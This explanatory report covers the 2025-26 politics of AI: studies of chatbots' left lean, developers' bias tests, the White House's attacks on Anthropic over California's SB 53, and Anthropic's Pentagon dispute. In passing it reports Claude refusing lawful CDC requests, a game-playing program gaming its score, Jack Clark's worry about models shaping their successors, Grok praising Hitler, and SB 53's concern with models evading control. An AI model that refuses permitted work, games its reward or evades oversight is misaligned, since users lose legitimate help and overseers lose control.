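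People who rate chatbots' answers have also found a left lean. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive evidence here, because Democrats had little reason to complain about answers that favoured their side.

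The participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. However, on one of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, a Gemini model tied with DeepSeek's as the furthest left of the six. The studies used different versions of Gemini and measured different things. A model can give left-wing answers when a researcher requires it to choose and still write a balanced paragraph in response to an ordinary question.

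*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how large the lean is. The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, asked each for their positions on four of 20 contested issues, and showed them one answer per issue. They based the prompts on real Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and converted participants' approval into a score from 0 to 1.

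GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. When the researchers told it to argue the liberal side, its answers scored 0.75 and 0.47, so the gap for ordinary answers was less than half the gap for deliberately partisan ones. Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama showed smaller gaps than GPT, and Grok showed almost none. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most of the models' answers pleased conservatives more.

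Much of the gap was easy to remove. When Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side and acknowledge the trade-offs, it scored 0.69 among liberals and 0.68 among conservatives. A developer can put such instructions in a model's system prompt without retraining it. Some people disliked the result, including one participant who wrote that school vouchers had no second side worth considering. Because approval is a poor guide to accuracy, the researchers tested only disputes about values, not facts.

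### Slant that nobody intended

A model may lean left because of the text it was trained on, even if its developer did not intend it to. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined several collections of training text that are open to researchers. Only about 5 per cent of the documents used in the first stage of training dealt with politics. On average across the collections, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one. In one collection used for later training, the ratio was more than six to one. The leading commercial developers keep their collections secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they have the same ratio.

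The preferences of the people who rate answers may add to the slant. During training, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those preferences. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested reward models that anyone can download, all of which scored left-leaning statements higher. The researchers then trained reward models on true and false statements, after removing the explicitly political content they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models still favoured the left-leaning statements.

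That last result suggests that the two goals in Trump's order, truth-seeking and neutrality, may conflict. Training a model to prefer true statements may shift its politics, even if the cause is a quirk in the wording of the training examples. A developer would then have to correct the shift without making the model less accurate.

The cause matters because, under the order, developers should not *intentionally* encode partisan judgments. A company that trains a model on ordinary web text and pays people to choose helpful answers has not clearly done so, even if its model leans left. It is harder to deny intent if the company edits its model to produce the owner's preferred opinion. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an example from July 2025, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization and it answered "misinformation and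 disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version answered that the threat was low birth rates.

The distinction between accidental and deliberate bias becomes less clear once a company has measured its model's slant. If it does nothing, a critic can say that it has chosen to keep the slant. If it retrains the model, it has to decide where the middle is. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, using a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on each subject and rewarding answers that fell halfway between them. They warn that the model would learn a skewed idea of balance from lopsided samples. The order could therefore make a developer that corrects an accidental bias look more deliberate than one that ignores it.

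### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias within four months of the order. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), released on 9 October, the company used about 500 questions on 100 topics. It asked about each topic in five ways, from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

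- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- expressing a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason.

OpenAI's test scored answers for political bias on a scale from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a very biased one. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that bias in the GPT-5 models was about 30 per cent lower. It found little or no bias when questions were neutral and moderate bias when they were highly charged. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative questions did.

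OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes many responses with no political content, because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, homework and code. OpenAI did not give the more useful figure, which is the share of political answers that show bias.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, objected that it had received biased answers to entirely neutral questions. It had asked which party was more responsible for that autumn's government shutdown and demanded a one-word answer. The question was calmly worded, but a one-word answer cannot be balanced. The group still found a real gap in OpenAI's evaluation, which excluded answers that rely on web searches. Answering a question about a shutdown that has just begun may require such a search.

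A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A typical pair consists of requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the tested model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, slightly behind Grok 4 at 96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97. GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

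A company that grades its own product may favour it, knowingly or not. Anthropic tested Claude with its system instructions, recently updated to call for political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. That probably helped Claude, although Gemini still came first.

The choice of grader seems to have mattered less. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers for even-handedness, and its grades agreed with Claude's 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. The two models' grades differed most on Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

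Phan and colleagues' results also suggest that models do not greatly favour themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself 45 per cent for framing the two sides similarly, while Gemini gave it 33, but Claude was also the most lenient judge of its commercial rivals. A more serious worry is that all these graders may have learned the same idea of balance, in which case their agreement shows only that they share that idea.

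Brookings complained that both companies revealed too little about how they built their tests. The complaint applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. This let Phan and colleagues repeat Anthropic's test on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53, far below the 96 that Anthropic reported for Grok 4. The difference may come from changes to the model or from how each team set it up.

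| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness in paired requests (Anthropic, 2025) | GPT-5: 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Similar framing of paired topics (Phan and colleagues, 2026) | GPT-5.5: 38% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 40.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 39% | Grok 4.3: 25% |
| Extra approval from the liberal side (Stray and colleagues, 2026) | GPT-5.4: 12 points | Gemini 3 Flash: 7 points | Claude Opus 4.6: 6 points | Grok 4.1: 1 point |

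Refusal rates depend just as heavily on the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent of its political requests, while Llama 4 refused 9 per cent and Grok 4 almost none. Those figures combine both sides, so they measure how cautious a model is, not which side it favours. The same Claude model often refused to choose an answer when Brookings gave it two political quizzes, even after repeated prompting. Anthropic had mostly asked for help with a task, such as writing an essay, whereas Brookings asked for the model's own preferences. A model can reasonably help with such tasks and still decline to state a preference.

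### What the companies changed, and when

Most of the known changes to the companies' rules came before Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025.

| Company | Change | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began training Claude to discuss politics without taking sides | Early 2024, before the order | To be fair and trustworthy to people of all politics |
| Google | Restricted Gemini's answers about elections | Early 2024, before the order | Caution about an important subject |
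| OpenAI | Told its models to explore controversial topics from several perspectives instead of avoiding them | February 2025, before the order | Intellectual freedom |
| Meta | Trained Llama 4 to refuse fewer political questions | April 2025, before the order | Leading models had leaned left because of their training data |
| xAI | Revised Grok | July 2025, before the order | Musk's objection to its answers |
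| Anthropic | Announced new system instructions on even-handedness | November 2025, after the order | The same as in 2024 |

The first five changes came before the July order, so it can't have caused them, but political pressure may have. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all acted after Trump called in January 2025 for AI free from ideological bias. The companies also had a commercial reason to act, since a chatbot that annoys half the electorate loses customers under any president. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

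Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the order by using tests of neutrality to tune their models. The evidence for a reaction is stronger for the published tests than for the rules behind them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned the order when it released its test, although Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's post as a response to an increasingly ideological fight over chatbots. Anthropic had already been reporting assessments of political bias with each new model since February 2025. OpenAI released the GPT-5 models about two weeks after the order, so it must have done most of the work to reduce their bias before Trump signed it.

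Meta's figures show why a company's claims about its own changes need an outside check. In April, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of debated political questions, down from 7 per cent for the previous version. In November, Anthropic measured a 9 per cent refusal rate for a Llama 4 model, the highest of any model it tested. The two companies used different questions, so both figures may be correct.

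### Did the answers move to the right?

There is little sign that the mainstream chatbots' answers became more conservative, as they should have if the companies had set out to please the administration. In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two questionnaires, using the wording from a 2024 study by David Rozado so that it could compare the results. It found no meaningful shift except in Grok. The comparison is incomplete because Gemini and the newest Claude model mostly refused to answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results are a reason to distrust questionnaires in general.

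Grok moved to the right on one of Brookings' two questionnaires, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal". The New York Times found similarly mixed results when it put survey questions to successive versions of Grok, whose owner openly wanted different answers. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

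Some drift also happens without any visible political cause. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* describes a journal article from early 2025, months before the order, in which Chinese researchers reported that OpenAI's models had shifted rightward over time, though many answers still leaned left. Starting in July 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate changed during the study. Comparing a model's answers on two dates a year apart cannot separate such drift from a company's response to Washington.

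The Washington Post tested six leading models about a year after the order. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, notes that the order had made Democrats fear a tilt to the right. The test found little sign of one. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93 per cent of the time. Grok leaned left more often than right, as did Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab. Brookings' questionnaires had placed Arya furthest to the right of the seven chatbots tested.

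### Political refusals and dangerous requests

None of these researchers or companies measured whether training a model to refuse fewer political questions also made it refuse fewer dangerous ones. OpenAI and Anthropic counted political refusals in their bias tests but did not report whether the same models had become more willing to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 political prompts, half of which rewarded full answers and penalised refusals and hedging. The model's helpfulness score on political requests rose from 52 to 95 per cent. When asked to choose between outcomes for different groups of people, the retrained model also valued lives of different races more equally than before, although the prompts had not targeted this. The change was welcome, but it shows that a small amount of political training can change a model's behaviour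 on other subjects, which is a reason to check for such effects. The researchers expect their method to preserve training that protects companies from legal liability, but their three tests of how far the effects spread did not include requests for help with weapons.

The clearest known failure after a company loosened its political rules was Grok's praise of Hitler in posts on X on 8 July 2025. Earlier that month, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted that instruction after the posts and later blamed a software change that had restored old instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct. These were system instructions, which xAI could change within hours. A developer that weakened a model's refusals through training might not notice until someone tested the model with dangerous requests.

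A developer could easily test this by sending the same set of weapons and cyberattack requests to a model before and after political retraining and comparing how often it helped. It could also avoid much of the risk by asking for balance in system instructions, as Stray and colleagues did, instead of retraining the model. But when Phan and colleagues tested a version of Anthropic's instructions for Claude, Claude framed opposing subjects more equally but gave less helpful answers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

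## Why did White House officials attack Anthropic in 2025?

On 14 October 2025, five days after OpenAI published its test for political bias, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's "AI and crypto czar", was accusing the company of using regulation to rig the market. He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

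Vance had made a general version of this charge in Paris without naming a company. Sacks's accusation is easier to test because he named Anthropic, which had recently supported a California law whose costs anyone could look up.

### Clark's creature in the dark

Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had published the text of a conference speech the day before. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled lying in bed as a child, afraid of shapes that turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he said, people switch on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Engineers grow a model more than they design it, and have to test it afterwards to learn what it can do.

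Clark supported his argument with examples from his own work. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program never finished the race because it could score more by circling through the same barrel, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark sees the same problem in a chatbot trained to score well on an imperfect measure of helpfulness. He added that models had begun to write some of the code for their successors, and that he could not rule out a future model wanting to influence its successor's design.

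Clark's main fear was therefore loss of human control, a severe risk that Lutnick had left out of CAISI's mandate in June. His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted developers to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He did not mention licences or any state law. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that a crisis would surely come, and that people like those in his audience should have policies ready. A reader who already distrusted Anthropic could take this as a plan to use public alarm to get regulation passed.

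### A week of replies

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A day after Sacks's post, Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that frustration with the company had been building for months.

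Sacks denied targeting anyone. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as saying that officials had only expressed "a policy disagreement". He said Anthropic had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". His evidence included Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord" and Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024.

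Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped write the AI action plan, then joined in. He attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" whose members, he said, wanted to use their influence in California to make laws for the whole country. On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. He disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

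In the same exchange, Sacks wrote that the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) republished. In less than a week, he had gone from accusing Anthropic of protecting its business to accusing it of promoting an ideology.

Amodei replied the next day in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed the company's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, its praise for the action plan, and the former Trump officials on its advisory council. He twice cited Vance with approval. On bias, he cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found an earlier Claude model less biased than most major competitors' models.

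Amodei's tone was conciliatory, but he did not withdraw any of the positions that had angered Sacks. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This only partly answers the accusation of regulatory capture, because such a strategy would target start-ups that train rival models and take revenue from Anthropic, not those that pay to build apps on Claude.

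### The failed ban on state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and states had begun to write their own. In the first half of 2025, the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending legislation. The White House argued that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), and Amodei objected that it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal standard.

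The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed, so the moratorium was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Still, many organisations and quite a few Republicans had opposed it, which makes it hard to hold one company "principally responsible" for its failure.

Anthropic then became the only major developer to endorse SB 53, a California bill on severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, 15 days before Sacks's post. In 2024, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

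According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law addresses foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. It does not regulate what a model says about race, sex or politics, so Sacks's phrase "woke AI" does not describe it.

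### Who pays for SB 53?

If Anthropic had supported SB 53 to keep out small rivals, the law should cost those rivals more, for their size, than it costs Anthropic. Small developers should then object to it and other large ones should welcome it. The duties depend on how much computing power a developer has used for training and on its revenue:

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and is not training one | None |
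| Above that threshold, with revenue of up to $500 million a year | Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false claims about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
| Above that threshold, with revenue of more than $500 million | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use; give staff an anonymous way to report dangers |

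The computing threshold is the same as the general threshold in Biden's reporting requirement, and very few start-ups could afford to reach it. A start-up that did would mostly have to publish information that it would put on its website anyway. The expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei put Anthropic's annual run rate at $7 billion, 14 times that amount.

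The bill's history also counts against the charge. Legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. A company trying to burden small rivals would have wanted a lower threshold, but Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption.

The objections to SB 53 don't fit Sacks's theory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The groups complained that the bill focused on large developers and neglected small ones, which could build equally dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. No major developer besides Anthropic supported the bill, although under his theory all of them would benefit from a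 rule that kept out newcomers.

A subtler version of the charge fits the evidence better: Anthropic was trying to raise costs for large rivals such as Google and Meta, not for start-ups. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It therefore has to spend little to comply, but a large competitor that had skipped such work would have to catch up. Anthropic made a similar point in its letter, warning that without a law developers might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

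A sincere company would also support the bill. A developer that pays for weeks of testing because it fears a catastrophe has two reasons to want its competitors to test too, because the danger would fall and it would no longer lose business by being careful. It is impossible to tell from Anthropic's support which reason mattered more. The law would be a weak barrier to competition anyway, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

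The 2025 law doesn't burden start-ups, but Sacks could reply that thresholds don't last. California's legislators wrote in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend every year whether to change the act's definitions. Extending an existing reporting system to smaller companies is easier than creating one, so there is good reason to watch future amendments.

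### The cost of many state laws

Sacks's argument about the number of state laws is much stronger than his argument about SB 53. New York's legislature had passed its own bill on severe risks, the RAISE Act, before California finished SB 53. The two bills defined the dangers similarly, but the committee's analysis lists several differences. New York would have required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allowed 15 days unless people were in imminent danger. New York's fines reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. A developer operating in both states would need two procedures for the same incident, and the second would add no safety.

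Large developers can afford to comply with different AI laws in each state. Compliance is harder for a small company that sells, say, software for screening job applicants in 30 states, each with its own definition of discrimination and paperwork. The administration counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*. Most bills never become law, but companies have to track the ones that might.

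Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is also the best support for the charge of regulatory capture. It helped preserve every state AI law, including those that apply to companies far too small to be covered by SB 53. Anthropic may not have wanted that result, but its start-up rivals and customers would bear more of the cost than it would.

Amodei answered that he preferred a single federal standard, that he had proposed one months earlier, and that the technology was moving too fast to wait for Congress. SB 53 reduces some duplication by overriding local rules within California and letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. But California can't stop New York from setting a different deadline. Only Congress could fully solve the problem, and in 2025 the White House had asked it to remove state rules before agreeing on federal ones.

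### The order on "truthful outputs"

After Congress failed to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so through Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, a standard close to what Anthropic said it wanted.

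Trump repeated Sacks's argument that differing state laws hurt start-ups most. According to the text in the Federal Register, he also argued that states were increasingly requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results". He told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

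Anti-discrimination rules could force a model to give false results in some cases. If a bank's model accurately estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay a loan, and one ethnic group has a higher average risk, a state that required equal approval rates might force the bank to use estimates it knew were less accurate. The argument is weaker for a shortlist of job applicants, because the "best" applicants are a matter of the employer's judgment, so a shortlist can't be true or false. It fails where a model marks people down for their names, since correcting that error makes the model more accurate. Trump did not cite a case in which Colorado's law had produced a false result.

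SB 53 does not require developers to alter any output, so the truthfulness argument does not apply to it. But it might fall under another part of the order, in which Trump told Commerce to identify laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements. A company or the task force could extend the censorship argument to compelled speech and argue that a state may not force a developer to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

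Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. He left room for further exemptions but listed none for state laws on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. He unveiled a legislative framework in March 2026.

### Limits on surveillance

In September 2025, two senior officials also complained that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the company's acceptable use policy prohibited domestic surveillance and so restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. In some cases, Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so contractors could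 not easily switch to another.

The officials suspected that Anthropic enforced its policy selectively for political reasons, and one said the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how agencies do their jobs. They had a point about clarity, because Anthropic did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. OpenAI, by contrast, prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that legally authorised monitoring was acceptable. But Anthropic's policy had been in force for a long time, which makes it less likely that the company wrote it to obstruct Trump. The policy also barred customers from using Claude to identify content "to censor on behalf of a government organization", as Gizmodo quotes it, and the administration had itself promised to stop officials from using AI to censor Americans.

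### Why Anthropic and not its competitors?

Officials did not attack OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI in the same way that autumn, which helps to narrow down the reason.

Anthropic's concern about severe risks can't be the whole explanation, because officials tolerated safety work at its competitors. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the same public warning about human extinction as Amodei, and California's legislators found that the major developers had all adopted safety frameworks. Anthropic did talk about danger more often and more vividly than the others in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it irritated Trump's technology allies by presenting itself as more safety-conscious.

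Political bias in Anthropic's models explains the attacks even less, although Sacks applied the phrase "woke AI" to the company. American users had found OpenAI's models more slanted, and the historically inaccurate images had come from Google.

Anthropic's lobbying on state law fits the evidence much better. Anthropic was the only one of the five to endorse SB 53, Sacks attacked it about two weeks after the bill became law, and both he and Krishnan complained specifically about California. Musk's case fits less well, because he had publicly supported the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and Sacks still welcomed his endorsement a year later. Musk had since spent heavily to elect Trump, which suggests that officials were more willing to forgive a political ally.

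Amodei had endorsed Harris and was "noticeably absent" from White House technology events that OpenAI's leaders attended, according to Axios, though he noted that he had met Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. Sacks later complained that Anthropic had hired officials who had worked on Biden's AI policy, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). In a leaked 2026 memo, Amodei blamed the administration's hostility on Anthropic's support for regulation and its failure to donate or offer "dictator-style praise". He contrasted the lack of donations with the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to a pro-Trump fund, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but Sacks had also cited Amodei's politics when explaining the quarrel.

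State lobbying therefore best explains the timing and content of the attack, and political distance best explains its hostility. The comparison can't fully separate the two, because Anthropic differed from its competitors in both respects. Sacks may also have had personal interests. Axios noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles, and asked whether he was hypocritical to accuse someone else of regulatory capture.

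Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties on 4 December to repair relations, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. Trump signed the order against state laws a week later, and in 2026 the disagreement over acceptable use led to Anthropic's exclusion from defence work. The events of 2025 suggested to other developers that they could keep testing for severe risks without being attacked, as long as they did not ask a state to require it. But SB 53 was meant to keep careful developers from having to rely on their competitors' goodwill.

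## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, but in March 2026 it formally labelled the company a risk to national security after a dispute over one contract term. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not sell it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack people without a human decision. Two courts have since judged the Pentagon's response under different statutes and reached opposite results.

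Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from emails and declarations that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Two limits on paper

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's acceptable use policy for that work was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

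These prohibitions were purely contractual. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but it could not block an answer, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an official had used Claude to track Americans en masse, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else before it could claim a breach of contract.

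The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The one documented problem with refusals was a small one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. The model's safeguards led it to refuse some of the agency's lawful requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

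### From the first emails to the ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause making Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued over those two by email and exchanged draft language.

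Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and a mistake could be grave. Better models and tests could in principle remove that objection. His objection to surveillance had more to do with the law. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, but a model can read them all and assemble a profile of each person. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this. If he was right, a promise to use Claude lawfully would protect Americans less than it appears to. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

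On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term, under a heading that favored "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, the Pentagon was demanding a right it did not plan to use. But a contract can remain in force after the Pentagon's plans change, which gave each side a reason to hold out.

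By then the quarrel was public. In January, Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was there, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to impose his reporting requirement, to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are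 hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous a supplier to use and the second that the government needs its product.

On 26 February Amodei replied in public that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its people "Leftwing nut jobs". Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from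 using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

Civilian agencies began dropping Anthropic within hours or days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, the Treasury ended its use, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything. GSA withdrew Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and released its draft ban on refusals a week later.

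The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, dated his four-page risk assessment 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that challenges under one of them can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue both there and in San Francisco. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

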